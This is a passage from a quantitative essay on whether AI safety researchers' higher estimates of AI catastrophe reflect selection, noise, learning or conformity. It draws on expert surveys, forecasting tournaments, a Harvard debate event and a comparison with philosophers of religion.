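The noise share, r, is the noise term divided by σ². With a spread of 2, the total variance is 4, so a noise term of 1.2 makes r equal to 0.3. Noise in this sense can persist. If somebody made a mistake in 2015 and has given the same number ever since, the mistake still counts as noise.

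*Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar, 2014) argues that forecasters often differ more because of what they know and how they think than because of measurement noise. If that is true of catastrophe estimates, r could be low, although some ways of thinking are themselves mistaken. This section uses "noise" to mean only error. *Partial Information Framework* (2015) uses the word more broadly, dividing a forecast's distance from the truth into bias and noise and counting differences in what forecasters know as noise.

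How respondents interpret a question can change their estimates substantially. In *"Existential risk from AI" survey results*, Bensinger quotes a safety researcher who gave a 50% chance that AI systems' failure to do what people intended would make the future drastically less valuable. Under a narrower reading of the question, the same person would have said about 15%. That difference of 1.73 in log-odds comes from interpretation alone, and it is nearly as large as the gap between the two professions. Another respondent gave 56% but would have said 38% if taking the question literally. The machine-learning surveys have the same problem. AI Impacts lists uncertainty about exactly which "extremely bad" outcomes respondents had in mind among its survey's main weaknesses.

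### What selection does to errors

Suppose 100 people all start with an estimate of 5%. Evidence raises the log-odds of 50 of them by 1 and lowers the log-odds of the other 50 by 1. Mistakes then raise the log-odds of half of each group by 1 and lower those of the other half by 1. Twenty-five people end up 2 higher, at 28%. If those 25 go into safety work, they will give estimates of 28% when their evidence alone supports only 12.5%, because half of the increase in their log-odds came from mistakes.

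In this example r is 0.5, and half of the entrants' extra worry is error. The same rule holds for bell curves. If noise makes up a fraction r of the variance, then on average it also makes up a fraction r of any person's distance from the middle of the pool. Averaging over everyone who enters gives

entrants' overestimate = r × gap

For the gap of 1.85 between 5% and 25%, the results are:

| Noise share (r) | Overestimate in log-odds | Safety median without it |
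|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 25% |
| 0.3 | 0.55 | 16% |
| 0.6 | 1.11 | 10% |
| 1 | 1.85 | 5% |

The formula doesn't include the entry rate or the correlation between belief and entry. A weaker correlation makes the gap smaller, but it shrinks the noise and the information in the same proportion.

The rule applies only to the part of the gap that selection produced. If selection produced half the gap and r is 0.6, the overestimate is 0.55 and the corrected median is 16%. The results would be the same if selection had produced the whole gap and r were 0.3. Experience in the field may also introduce errors, but this formula does not measure them.

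The rule also assumes that noise is unrelated to information, and that an error draws a person towards the field as strongly as evidence that shifts their estimate by the same amount. People may distrust their hunches when choosing a career and act only on beliefs they can defend, which would leave less noise among the entrants. But an anxious temperament might both raise people's estimates and attract them to work on disasters, which would leave more noise. Finally, the rule assumes that people's errors are independent, so that they average out to zero across the pool.

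Comparing the two groups would not reveal an error that everyone shares. Suppose a popular but faulty argument has raised everybody's log-odds by 1. Without it, the machine-learning median would be 1.9% and the safety median 11%, but the gap in log-odds would still be 1.85. With r at 0.6, removing the noise lowers the safety median to 10%, and removing the shared error as well lowers it to 4%. If everyone's log-odds are instead too low by 1, perhaps because people find it hard to imagine anything unprecedented, the safety median after removing noise should be 23% rather than 10%.

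### Evidence on the noise share

The best way to measure noise is to compare forecasts with what happened. The bias–information–noise decomposition does this by estimating how much each of the three contributes to a forecaster's accuracy. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) applies it to language models trained to forecast under different scoring rules. Training with the Brier score, a common rule, improved the forecasts largely by adding information and did little to reduce noise, while training with a logarithmic rule reduced noise considerably. But the method needs many forecasts on questions with known answers, and nobody yet knows whether AI will cause a catastrophe.

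The next best approach is to ask the same people the same question twice. If each answer consists of a lasting opinion plus an independent temporary error, the correlation between the two answers equals the share of the variance that comes from lasting opinions. A correlation of 0.7 would mean that 30% of the variance comes from temporary error.

The 2023 survey of machine-learning authors comes close to doing this, since nearly everyone answered both the overall-impact question and one of the extinction questions. No published figure seems to exist for how well each person's two answers match, but anyone could calculate it from the public data. Ranking the answers first would avoid the problem that log-odds are undefined at 0%.

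Grace and colleagues report that 38% of respondents gave 10% or more on the overall-impact question and 47% did so on the general version. These published totals only set limits on how many people gave answers on opposite sides of 10%. Even if everyone kept the same place in the ranking, about 9% must have done so. If the two answers were completely unrelated, about 49% would have.

Matching each person's answers to the two questions would also help explain why the spread is about 1.3 on the overall-impact question and 2.4 on the general version. If the overall-impact format only squeezes high answers together, people should rank in roughly the same order on both. If the general version adds random error, the rankings should differ a lot.

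Some answers were plainly careless. Asked when AI would reach various milestones, about 200 of some 2,750 respondents gave at least one answer in which the probability of having reached a milestone fell over time, which is impossible. But those answers made up only about 3% of the total, and Grace and colleagues removed them.

Bensinger's survey allows a rough calculation for safety researchers. Bensinger asked two closely related questions, and the write-up gives both answers for 27 of the 44 respondents. In log-odds, the correlation between the answers is about 0.8, or 0.7 without the two most extreme respondents, who answered about 2% and 97%. So about 20% to 30% of the variance in each answer is not shared with the other.

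Some of the difference between people's two answers reflects a real difference between the questions. One person gave 20% for too little safety research and 90% for unintended behaviour, because they thought that avoiding disaster would take much more than technical research. This makes the temporary noise look larger than it is. But people answered both questions on the same form and could make their answers consistent, which makes the noise look smaller. Many respondents told Bensinger that their probabilities were uncertain or unstable, or that they might answer differently after more thought. One gave ranges instead of single numbers, including 10% to 90%, which is more than twice as wide as the gap between the two groups.

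Estimates made months or years apart are a better test, because people have had time to forget what they said. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), a report on the 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues, compares that survey's forecasts of human-level AI with forecasts from 2016. The overall distribution hardly changed. The 49 people who answered the same version of the question both times gave later forecasts in 2019, but the change was not statistically significant. A stable overall distribution is weak evidence that individual opinions are stable, because it would look the same if people had swapped answers.

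The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a larger comparison. In the summer of 2025 and again about nine months later, 264 experts and superforecasters predicted how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-level scale, where level 8 is a "technology of the century" such as electricity. In the second survey, 74% stayed within one level of their first forecast, 15% raised it by more than one level, and 11% lowered it by more than one level.

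If the changes follow a bell curve, their standard deviation is about 0.9 levels. The share of noise this implies depends on how much the panelists disagree. If their forecasts have a standard deviation of 1 level, 39% of the variance would be temporary, and if the standard deviation is 1.5 levels, only 17% would be. Both figures probably overstate temporary noise, because AI advanced a great deal in those nine months and some people changed their forecasts for good reasons. The forecasts were also about how important AI will be, which is a different question from whether it will cause a catastrophe.

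For the same panel, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that disagreement between forecasters accounts for 51% of the total variation in their forecasts, while each forecaster's own stated uncertainty accounts for 49%. Neither figure is r, the fraction of the disagreement that is noise. Stated uncertainty is not noise, since someone who gives a fair coin a 50% chance of landing heads is as uncertain as possible about the result but has made no error. The 51% figure includes all of the disagreement and does not measure how much of it is error.

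### How far a hint can move people

The most dramatic evidence that these numbers are unreliable comes from a test related to the 2022 forecasting tournament. Grace and colleagues report that college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude, depending on how the researchers asked. The much lower estimates came from people who first saw examples of unlikely events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of dying from a lightning strike, and then had to answer in the form "1 in X". A drop of a full six orders of magnitude from 5% would give 1 in 20 million, a change of nearly 14 in log-odds, which is more than seven times the gap between safety researchers and machine-learning researchers.

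The examples moved a whole group in the same direction, so this is mainly evidence of shared error and less direct evidence about r. But if a few examples can move people that far, accidental hints such as a recent news story could push individuals up or down by smaller amounts.

AI Impacts doubts that the result matters much for its own survey. In its FAQ, it notes that researchers have seen the effect only once and that nobody knows whether the lower answers are more accurate. It also argues that people who think about AI risk for a long time will come across other unlikely events, so their estimates should fall if the effect is strong. In its survey, people who had thought more about the subject gave similar or somewhat higher estimates. This is a reasonable argument against an effect of six orders of magnitude among researchers, but it doesn't rule out much smaller effects, and a shift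 of 1 in log-odds would be enough to matter here.

### Steady opinions can be wrong

Asking people the same question twice can reveal only the noise that changes between their answers, so it gives a lower bound on r. Suppose 20% of the variance is temporary error, 40% is lasting error and 40% is information. The two sets of answers would have a correlation of 0.8, which implies that r is at least 0.2, but r is actually 0.6. The correlation could even be 1 when r is 1, if everyone had made up a number years ago and remembered it perfectly. The bound is valid only if people understand the question the same way both times and nothing changes their minds in between.

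Temporary error matters less for selection than lasting error does, because an error made on the day of a survey cannot have influenced an earlier career choice. In this example, selection acts on the 80% of the variance that lasts, and half of that is error. The entrants' overestimate is therefore 0.5 times the gap instead of 0.6, and the corrected median is 12% instead of 10%. Correcting the safety researchers' estimates mainly requires knowing what share of their lasting disagreement with the pool is mistaken, and even a perfect measurement of how much people's answers fluctuate would not reveal that.

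### Which value of r each side needs

People who trust the pool's median argue that errors cancel out in a large group. Grace and colleagues make a cautious version of this argument. They note that experts on a subject are often poor forecasters, and that few people can be close to the truth when they disagree this much. But the average of many noisy predictions can still be fairly accurate. Even if the whole spread of 2 in log-odds were independent noise, the median of the 1,321 answers to the general version would typically be off by only about 0.07. Surveying more safety researchers would not cancel their errors in the same way, because people whose errors raise their estimates are more likely to become safety researchers.

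On this argument, the pool's median of 5% is roughly right only if r is high. If "roughly right" means that the corrected estimate has at most 1.5 times the odds of the median, the corrected estimate can be no higher than 7.3%, which requires r to be at least 0.78.

People who trust the safety researchers' estimates reply that these researchers know more about the subject. By the same standard, the safety researchers' median of 25% is roughly right if the estimate is still at least 18% after the noise is removed, which requires an r of 0.22 or less. The corrected estimate is closer to their median when r is below 0.5 and closer to the pool's when r is above 0.5. At exactly 0.5 it is 12%, which is equally far from both medians in log-odds. If the gap is only 1.1, both requirements are easier to meet, because the pool's median is roughly right when r is at least 0.63 and the safety researchers'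 median is roughly right when r is at most 0.37.

Besides the right value of r, the case for the pool's median requires that the errors cancel out. *Surprisingly Rational* (2012) describes a model in which random memory errors push average judgements in one direction. Suppose people estimate how common an event is by recalling past cases, and they misremember whether it happened in 5% of them. If the event happens 1% of the time, their average estimate will be 5.9%, because there are far more non-events to misremember as events. In the paper's experiments, several combinations of people's probability estimates were off by almost exactly the same average amount, as the model predicts. The model applies only loosely to AI catastrophes, since nobody can recall past ones, but it gives a reason to suspect that a crowd's estimates of very unlikely events are too high.

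Answers about timing show that a large group of AI researchers can be wrong together. In the 2023 survey, half of the respondents were given a probability and estimated how many years it would take for machines to have that chance of being able to do every task. The other half were given a number of years and estimated the probability. One half put a 50% chance 17 years away, and the other put it 34 years away. Each half contained more than 800 people, so individual errors should have largely cancelled out, but at least one of the two answers must be badly wrong.

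Averaging out errors also doesn't supply missing information. In the town below the dam, averaging the guesses of 95 people who haven't read the inspection report measures very precisely what people think without reading it.

The safety researchers' case has a matching weakness, because real information can be one-sided. Suppose everyone in the town starts at 5%. One report describes cracks and should multiply the odds of failure by 6.3, while another describes recent repairs and should divide them by the same factor. People who read only the report on the cracks say 25% and volunteer for the repair crew. Their estimates contain no noise, but anyone who had read both reports would say 5%. So even an r of 0 would not justify the 25%. The safety researchers would also need to have seen the best evidence on the other side, and the filtering of arguments that Trammell described makes that less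 likely.

A low r also doesn't necessarily mean that the risk is high. Satopää and colleagues show that when forecasters hold different information, the average of their probabilities is usually too close to 50%. The correction is to move it towards 0% or 100%, whichever is nearer, by an amount that depends on how much their information overlaps. Multiplying the log-odds by 1.5, for example, would reduce an average of 5% to 1.2%. Whether this is justified depends on what a person with no evidence should believe. If they should start at 50%, forecasters who average 5% have collectively seen a lot of reassuring evidence, and pooling it should lower the estimate further. If they should start at 5%, the average gives no reason for an adjustment.

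There is no good measurement of r for catastrophe estimates, but values near 0 and 1 are both hard to believe. An r below 0.22 would mean that error accounts for less than a quarter of the disagreement, even though only 10% of the pool has thought a great deal about the subject. An r above 0.78 would mean that very little of the disagreement comes from differences in knowledge or from the differences in meaning that Bensinger's respondents described. A range of 0.3 to 0.7 seems more reasonable. If selection produced the whole gap and there is no shared error, an r in that range would put the safety researchers' median, with the noise removed, between 8% and 16%.

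The public survey data could narrow this range. The 2023 respondents reported how much they had thought about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, from "I can't remember thinking about this" to "a particular interest of mine". Those who chose the first answer presumably have little information about the subject. If their estimates are as spread out as everyone else's, information probably explains little of the spread in the pool, and r is likely to be near the top of the range.

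## Do study and membership of the field raise estimates?

Working in AI safety could change people's catastrophe estimates, though the models so far have mostly treated those estimates as formed before people join. Someone who joins with an estimate of 15% and spends three years testing AI models for dangerous abilities might end up at 25% or 8%.

Adding this entry effect (τ) to the partial selection model gives

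gap = ρσλ(q) + τ

Here ρσλ(q) is the part of the gap that selection produces. This part is less than 1.85 if τ is positive and more than 1.85 if τ is negative.

The answer depends on when the baseline estimate is measured. Suppose a student puts the risk at 5% at age 18, raises that to 20% after reading the arguments at 19, and takes a safety job at 23. An employer who first asked on the student's first day of work would record 20% and attribute the high estimate to selection, while a teacher who had asked at 18 would attribute most of it to study. The entry effect as defined here includes studying the arguments, so the baseline is the estimate a person held before reading them.

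### Learning and its rivals

A volunteer on the dam repair crew might become more worried after joining for several reasons. Perhaps they inspected the wall and found cracks that nobody had noticed, which is learning. Perhaps they eat lunch every day with worried people and have come to share their view, which is conformity. They may also have a career interest in the dam being seen as dangerous, because the town would cut the repair budget that pays their wages if it thought the dam was sound. Or perhaps the foreman passes on every report of a crack but no reports of successful repairs. All four would raise τ, but only learning gives the rest of the town a reason to worry more.

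If conformity moves all colleagues' estimates the same proportion of the way towards their average, the spread shrinks but the average doesn't change. This could correct a weakness in the partial selection model, which produces too wide a spread. With a spread of 2 in the pool and a correlation of 0.35, the model gives safety researchers' estimates a spread of 1.89, while the answers at the 2026 summit had a spread of about 1.35. If everyone moved 29% of the way towards the group's average, the spread would fall to 1.35 and the median would still be 25%.

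Conformity can raise the median only if newcomers join people who are already more worried than they are. Suppose established researchers give an estimate of 40% and newcomers arrive at 15%. To reach 25%, the newcomers would have to move almost half of the distance to 40%, measured in log-odds. That is possible, but it would still leave the established researchers' 40% unexplained.

Academic fields offer some evidence that people absorb views from those around them. *Religious beliefs and philosophical views* (De Cruz, 2018) recounts the philosopher G. A. Cohen's observation that most Oxford graduate students of his generation accepted the distinction between statements that are true by definition and statements that are true because of how the world is, while most Harvard students rejected it. Both groups could give arguments, but a student's university seems to have strongly influenced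 which arguments they found convincing. Working at a particular AI safety organisation may have a similar effect. MIRI's staff gave much higher estimates than other respondents in Bensinger's survey, but people also choose employers who agree with them, so that difference could come from selection within the field.

A safety researcher's job and status depend partly on other people thinking that the risk is high, which may raise the researcher's own estimate. But career interest can be used to explain almost any estimate, since people who sell AI have an interest in thinking that the risk is low. Many technical safety researchers have skills that other AI employers want, which weakens the financial motive, though not the desire for status. The effect of career interest is also hard to test. One could check whether people's estimates fall after they leave the field, but people whose estimates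 have already fallen are probably more likely to leave.

Repetition can raise estimates even when every argument is sound. Suppose an argument justifies an increase of 0.5 in log-odds, which takes someone from 5% to 8%. They then hear it from nine more people and give each retelling a tenth of the weight they gave the original. This adds another 0.45 and takes them to 12%, although they have learned nothing since the first hearing. A person who works in AI safety will hear the main arguments for concern far more than ten times.

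### Researchers who have thought about it more

The 2023 survey of machine-learning authors allows a rough estimate of τ. On the extinction questions, Grace and colleagues found a median of 9% among respondents who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, and 5% among those who had thought "little" or "very little" about them. The difference is 0.63 in log-odds, about a third of the working gap of 1.85.

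If thinking about the subject caused that difference, and joining AI safety has the same effect, τ is 0.63 and selection has to explain only 1.22. At an entry rate of 1%, ρσ falls from 0.69 to 1.22/2.67, or 0.46. Matching the summit's spread then requires a pool with a spread of 1.42, and the correlation is 0.46/1.42, or 0.32. The other entry rates change in a similar way:

| Entry rate | Correlation needed if τ = 0 | Correlation needed if τ = 0.63 |
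|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| 1% | 0.46 | 0.32 |
| 5% | 0.57 | 0.40 |
| 10% | 0.64 | 0.46 |

These correlations are easier to believe than those without an entry effect. In the 1% row, someone who puts the risk at 25% before studying it needs to be only about three times as likely to enter the field as someone who puts it at 5%, instead of five or six times. The typical recruit starts at 15%, and the entry effect raises their estimate to 25%.

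Whose estimate to trust depends a good deal on what the entry effect, τ, consists of. Suppose the noise share is 0.5, so that half of the 1.22 due to selection is error. If τ is all learning, the safety researchers' median should be about 15% once the noise is removed. If τ is all conformity or one-sided reading, it has to be removed too, and the median should be about 9%.

Prior concern, rather than thinking about the subject, might explain the 0.63 difference. Discussing a related comparison from the same survey, Grace and colleagues warn that people may think a lot about the topic because they are already concerned. Even a weak tendency of this kind could produce the whole difference. Suppose 40% of researchers think a lot about the subject and the spread of estimates is 2. A correlation of 0.2 between worry and the inclination to think about AI's impacts would then separate the two groups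 by 0.63, even if thinking about the subject never changed anyone's estimate.

Most people answer in round numbers and few write 9%, so a median of 9% implies that almost exactly half of the group gave 10% or more. If 42% of the people who had thought little also gave 10% or more, a difference of eight percentage points was enough to move the median from 5% to 9%. On a bell curve with a spread of 2, that difference corresponds to a shift of about 0.4.

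The group that had thought a lot presumably included some safety researchers, since some safety researchers publish at the surveyed venues. If they made up a tenth of the group and had a median of 25%, the median of the others would be about 7.6%, and the difference would shrink to 0.45. But a machine-learning author who has thought "a lot" about AI's impacts has probably spent much less time on the subject than a full-time safety researcher, so the effect of a whole career could be larger than this comparison suggests. The estimate of 0.63 for τ is more likely to be too high than too low, mainly because people who are concerned about AI's impacts tend to think about them more as a result.

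Two tables in the same paper on the overall-impact question contradict each other, so they can't serve as further evidence. In one, 71% of the people who had thought more gave an extremely bad outcome a chance above 10%, compared with 34% of those who had thought less. In the other, the median is 5% for both groups, but a group's median must be above 10% if 71% of its members gave answers above 10%.

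The table with the 71% also fits badly with the survey's totals. It covers 1,734 people, and its percentages imply that about 1,000 of them gave more than 10%. Only about 1,030 people in the whole sample of 2,704 gave 10% or more, so hardly any of the remaining 970 could have done so. The two tables are also inconsistent on extremely good outcomes. Swapping the columns of the first table would fix that inconsistency but not the problem with the 71%. Neither table can be relied on until it is recalculated from the answers that AI Impacts published.

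### Do people worry less because they know less?

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* looks at knowledge more directly, by asking AI experts how familiar they were with particular ideas. The survey went to 1,090 people, mostly authors at the NeurIPS conference, and 111 replied. Around 9% of them were AI safety researchers, most of whom had taken part in a fellowship in Cambridge.

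One of the ideas was instrumental convergence, the prediction about shared sub-goals. It rests on the thought that almost any goal is easier to reach if nobody switches the system off. According to the survey's summary, 21% of experts "had heard of" the term, but the detailed results show that these were the experts who knew it well or fairly well. About 16% knew a little about it, and 63% had never heard of it or had only heard of it.

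People who knew the term better were less likely to agree that catastrophic risks from advanced AI are overstated, with a correlation of −0.23. Other answers followed the same pattern. Among those who knew about "scalable oversight", the problem of supervising systems more capable than their supervisors, 15% agreed that people can always just turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of everyone else.

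A correlation of −0.23 is weak, with familiarity accounting for about 5% of the variation in opinion. Much of the correlation may also come from including the safety researchers. On a five-point scale of agreement that the risks are overstated, they averaged 1.57, while academics averaged 3.27 and industry researchers 3.57. If the safety researchers were also 1.5 standard deviations more familiar with instrumental convergence than the other respondents, including them would by itself produce a correlation of roughly −0.17. In that case, most of the result would be another instance of the gap between the two professions. Recalculating the correlation without the safety researchers would be far more informative.

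The most concerned respondents knew more of the literature on AI risk but slightly less than the others about ordinary machine-learning concepts, so they were not simply better informed. Someone who thinks the risk literature is mostly speculation would not count familiarity with it as expertise.

The survey also included a small experiment in which each participant read one randomly chosen passage, so worried people could not choose to read more. Participants rated their agreement with nine statements before and after reading. Three passages warned about advanced technology, and the fourth was a magazine article about AI that mentioned neither human-level AI nor extinction. Concern rose slightly, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance. Only 87 people got that far, or about 22 per passage, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect. Still, the result makes it unlikely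 that reading a good essay for a few minutes would persuade many machine-learning researchers of the safety researchers' view.

### An evening at Harvard

A longer and livelier presentation seems to have had more effect. On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, argued to about 180 people at Harvard that advanced AI is likely to kill everyone. He spoke for 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for 35 minutes before the audience asked questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the answers of 89 people who completed a survey both before and after the event.

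Before Soares spoke, the audience's average estimate was already 50.5%, compared with 16.2% among the machine-learning authors who answered a similar question in 2023. After he spoke, the average was 56.9%. Twenty-nine people had raised their estimates, six had lowered them, and 54 had stayed in the same answer band.

In log-odds, the audience's average was 1.66 above the machine-learning authors' before the event and 1.92 above it afterwards, so about 87% of the final difference existed before the event. The choice to attend doesn't explain all of that earlier difference, because people answering the Harvard question were told to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, which probably raised their answers, and the two surveys were more than two years apart. Still, the example shows how membership can make a group more worried even if most of its worry comes from who joined.

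The event's effect of 0.26 in log-odds would take somebody from 5% to 6.4%. People who had known only a little about the subject moved further, by 12 percentage points on average, or about 0.5 in log-odds, which would take somebody from 5% to about 8%. That larger shift may be close to the effect of a first serious encounter with the arguments, though it may not last. The survey took place immediately after the talk, and some people may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker, even in an anonymous poll. Soares also co-wrote the paper that measured the event's persuasiveness.

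Further exposure seems to have done much less:

| Familiarity with the arguments before the event | People | Average change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | −4 |

The fall in the experts' estimates comes from only two people, so it could easily be chance. But the general pattern suggests that one can't estimate a career's effect by adding up the effects of hundreds of evenings like this one. Most of the change probably comes early, which for many recruits means before they apply for a safety job.

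Before the talk, attendees who knew a lot about AI risk gave about the same estimates as those who knew little. Studying the subject might still raise estimates, because the choice to attend could hide a connection between knowledge and worry in the wider population. Someone who knew nothing about AI risk was unlikely to attend unless they were already worried, while someone who had followed it for years might attend out of interest.

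### Months of argument

Forecasting projects have tested what happens when people who disagree about AI spend much longer on each other's arguments. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, participants debated for about four months and had incentives to share their best arguments, but neither the experts nor the superforecasters changed the other group's estimates much. The difference of 2.09 between superforecasters and AI experts is the gap that remained after the debate.

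A later project on AI was an adversarial collaboration, in which people on opposite sides work together to find out why they disagree. The concerned participants, all experts, finished with a median estimate of 20% for an existential catastrophe by 2100. The sceptics, mostly superforecasters, finished at 0.12%. Neither side had moved substantially towards the other. The final gap was 5.34 in log-odds, almost three times the gap between safety researchers and machine-learning researchers.

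Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates during the project. Three of the six said they did so because policymakers and the public had started paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4, so they learned from the news rather than from the sceptics.

These results make it harder to believe that safety researchers have decisive evidence they can simply pass on. Evidence strong enough to produce the whole gap between the professions should multiply the odds of anyone who accepts it by 6.3. That would have raised a sceptic's estimate from 0.12% to about 0.75%, but the sceptics' estimates did not rise nearly that much. The sceptics were no more successful at lowering the other side's estimates, so they don't seem to have had decisive evidence of safety either.

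Entering the field could still raise estimates a lot. Safety researchers might learn things that are hard to convey in a debate, as an engineer who has spent years around dams may get a feel for which cracks are serious. Or spending every day among worried colleagues might change people in a way that a few months of arguing with opponents does not. The debates are consistent with both explanations, though a safety researcher would prefer the first and a critic the second. They do suggest that hearing the arguments again has little effect on people who have already heard them.

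### What happened in philosophy of religion

Philosophers who specialise in religion are far more likely than other philosophers to believe in God. In a 2009 survey of the profession, 70 of the 101 specialists (69%) accepted or leaned towards theism, compared with 225 of the 1,702 others (13%). In a 2020 follow-up, 19% of philosophers overall were theists.

This resembles the gap between AI safety researchers and machine-learning researchers. A small group studies a question full-time and gives a very different answer from people in neighbouring fields. Perhaps the specialists know the best arguments for God's existence, or perhaps believers are drawn to the subject. This case is more useful because somebody asked the specialists what they had believed earlier.

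De Cruz ran an anonymous survey asking academic philosophers of religion whether their religious beliefs had changed over time, especially since they became philosophers. *Does Studying Philosophy Make You an Atheist?* (Rasmussen 2022) quotes the results. Seventeen people (12.2%) had gone from belief to non-belief, often as undergraduates when they met philosophical objections to theism. Thirteen (9.4%) had gone from atheism or agnosticism to belief.

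The percentages imply about 139 respondents, so a net four people, or three percentage points, moved towards non-belief. If 69% of the specialists are theists now, about 72% were before their training. Selection therefore explains the whole difference between them and other philosophers, and slightly more. Many of the reasons they gave for choosing the subject also presupposed faith, such as wanting to find arguments that would help convert others.

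We can estimate how strong that selection had to be by assuming that religious belief among philosophers follows a bell curve, and that the 16% of all respondents who are theists are those above some point on it. Specialists make up 5.6% of respondents. For 69% of them to be theists, the correlation between religious belief and the inclination to specialise must be about 0.68, or about 0.7 if 72% of specialists were theists when they started. Among theist philosophers, 24% specialise in religion, compared with only 2% of the others.

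Explaining the gap in AI requires a weaker link than this. At a similar entry rate of 5%, the partial selection model requires a correlation of 0.57 with no entry effect, or 0.40 with an entry effect of 0.63. So selection in at least one academic field is strong enough to explain the whole gap in AI, even though most jobs in that field have no formal test of belief.

The comparison with philosophy of religion has limits. Many people acquire their religion from their parents in childhood, and it is often part of their identity long before they hear of philosophy of religion. Few people form a catastrophe estimate in childhood, and many future safety researchers first meet the arguments as students, not long before they choose a career, so study can change their minds more easily.

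The survey also relied on people's memories and on volunteers from a philosophy mailing list and blogs. De Cruz points out that philosophers like to see themselves as guided by rational argument, and so may play down the influence of upbringing or feeling. If so, some people who say an argument changed their mind may have changed it for other reasons. Safety researchers recalling their views from five years ago would also be tempted to play down such influences.

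Rasmussen objects to reading the numbers as evidence that philosophy makes people less religious. Most of the respondents started as theists, so far more people could lose their faith than gain it. If 70% of the 139 started as believers, then 31% of non-believers (13 of 42) gained faith after studying philosophy, while 18% of believers (17 of 97) lost it.

If a typical group of 100 philosophers, 13 of them theists, all studied philosophy of religion and changed their minds at those rates, about 11 of the 13 would remain theists and 27 of the 87 non-believers would become theists. The share of theists would rise from 13% to 38%. Among the actual specialists, the share hardly changed because it started near the level at which losses and gains cancel out.

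This calculation almost certainly exaggerates the effect, because an atheist who decides to study religion for a living is probably more open to it than a typical atheist. But it shows a weakness in any study that follows only people who chose to enter the field. If safety researchers' median estimate stayed at 25% throughout their careers, such a study would find no effect from entering, even though the same work might raise a typical machine-learning researcher's estimate from 5% to 12%. Testing this would require giving the work to people who were not selected for their beliefs.

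### Measuring the effect directly

AI safety courses and fellowships could easily collect participants' estimates before and after the programme, but none seems to have published them. Comparing them would be useful, although it wouldn't separate the programme's effect from that of other events in AI during the same period. Alarming news, for example, could also raise the estimates of people who didn't take part.

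Fellowships reject most of their applicants, who could serve as a comparison group. A fellowship could ask every applicant for a catastrophe estimate on the application form, make clear that the answer won't affect the decision, and ask again a year later. It could then compare the applicants it only just accepted with those it only just rejected. The two groups should start out similar in ability and in worry about AI, so if the accepted group's estimates rise more, the programme probably caused the difference. Choosing among the borderline applicants by lottery would make the comparison more reliable.

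If individual estimates typically change by about 1 in log-odds over a year, this comparison could detect an effect of 0.63 fairly reliably with 40 people in each group. Detecting an effect of 0.3 would require about 175 in each group, which several programmes could reach by pooling their applicants. Some rejected applicants would join another fellowship, which would narrow the difference between the groups, but the organisers could ask about that too.

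A rise in the fellows' catastrophe estimates would not show whether they had learned something. To check, the organisers could also ask the fellows and the rejected applicants to forecast events that will be settled within the year, such as whether new models will pass particular tests of dangerous abilities or whether companies will report certain kinds of accident. If the fellows' catastrophe estimates rise and their forecasts become more accurate than the rejected applicants', learning is a plausible explanation. If their estimates rise but their forecasts get no better, conformity or one-sided reading becomes more likely. To distinguish conformity from one-sided reading, the organisers could add an equal amount of the best sceptical writing to the reading lists of half the groups, chosen at random.

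## Are machine-learning researchers selected for low estimates?

Machine-learning researchers chose their careers too, and somebody who thinks AI might kill everyone has a reason not to build it. The models so far leave out this choice and treat machine-learning researchers as a fair sample of the people who might have gone into safety work. If many people with high estimates stay out of machine learning, the 5% median is too low to serve as a baseline, and safety researchers look more unusual than they are.

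People who worry about AI may never enter machine learning, or may enter and then leave for safety work. Those who remain could also come to discount the dangers because their salaries, grants or reputations depend on AI progress. That would be a change of belief rather than selection, but a survey of the profession would produce much the same results in all three cases.

### Leaving for safety work

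Departures barely matter. Suppose 10 out of 1,000 machine-learning researchers leave for safety work, and their log-odds are on average 1.85 above everyone's. The average of the other 990 is then lower by

10 × 1.85 / 990 = 0.019

which takes a typical estimate from 5% to 4.9%. If 5% of researchers left instead of 1%, the drop would be 0.10 and the typical estimate would be 4.6%. Even that is an overestimate, because the conference surveys included any safety researchers who still publish at the same venues.

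Some people do leave over the danger. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports the resignation of Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, and mentions earlier high-profile departures from both companies over safety. Coxon had helped make models more capable by working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. But about one researcher in eight would have to leave to lower the profession's average by even 0.26, and nothing suggests that so many have left.

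### Never entering

Avoidance could matter much more, because the people who could have become machine-learning researchers greatly outnumber those who did. Suppose that 10% of a wider pool of mathematicians, physicists, engineers and programmers enter machine learning, that estimates in this pool have a spread of 1.5, and that the correlation between concern and the inclination to enter machine learning is −0.3.

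The formula for entrants' averages applies here too, with a negative correlation. At an entry rate of 10%, entrants' average inclination (λ) is 1.75. Machine-learning researchers' estimates are therefore below the wider pool's by

0.3 × 1.5 × 1.75 = 0.79

Machine-learning researchers' median is 5%, or −2.94 in log-odds, so the wider pool's median is −2.94 + 0.79 = −2.15, which is about 10%. The headline gap between safety researchers and machine-learning researchers is 1.85, so the gap between safety researchers and the wider pool is 1.85 − 0.79 = 1.06. On these assumptions, 43% of the headline gap exists because machine-learning researchers are less worried than the wider pool.

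The next table repeats the calculation for other correlations. Its last column shows how strongly belief and entry into safety work would have to correlate for selection into that work to explain the rest of the gap. That column assumes that the safety field is a hundredth the size of machine learning, and so takes in 0.1% of the wider pool.

| Correlation between concern and entering machine learning | Wider pool's median | Remaining gap | Belief–entry correlation needed for safety work |
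|---|---|---|---|
| +0.1 | 3.9% | 2.11 | 0.42 |
| 0 | 5% | 1.85 | 0.37 |
| −0.1 | 6.4% | 1.58 | 0.31 |
| −0.3 | 10.4% | 1.06 | 0.21 |

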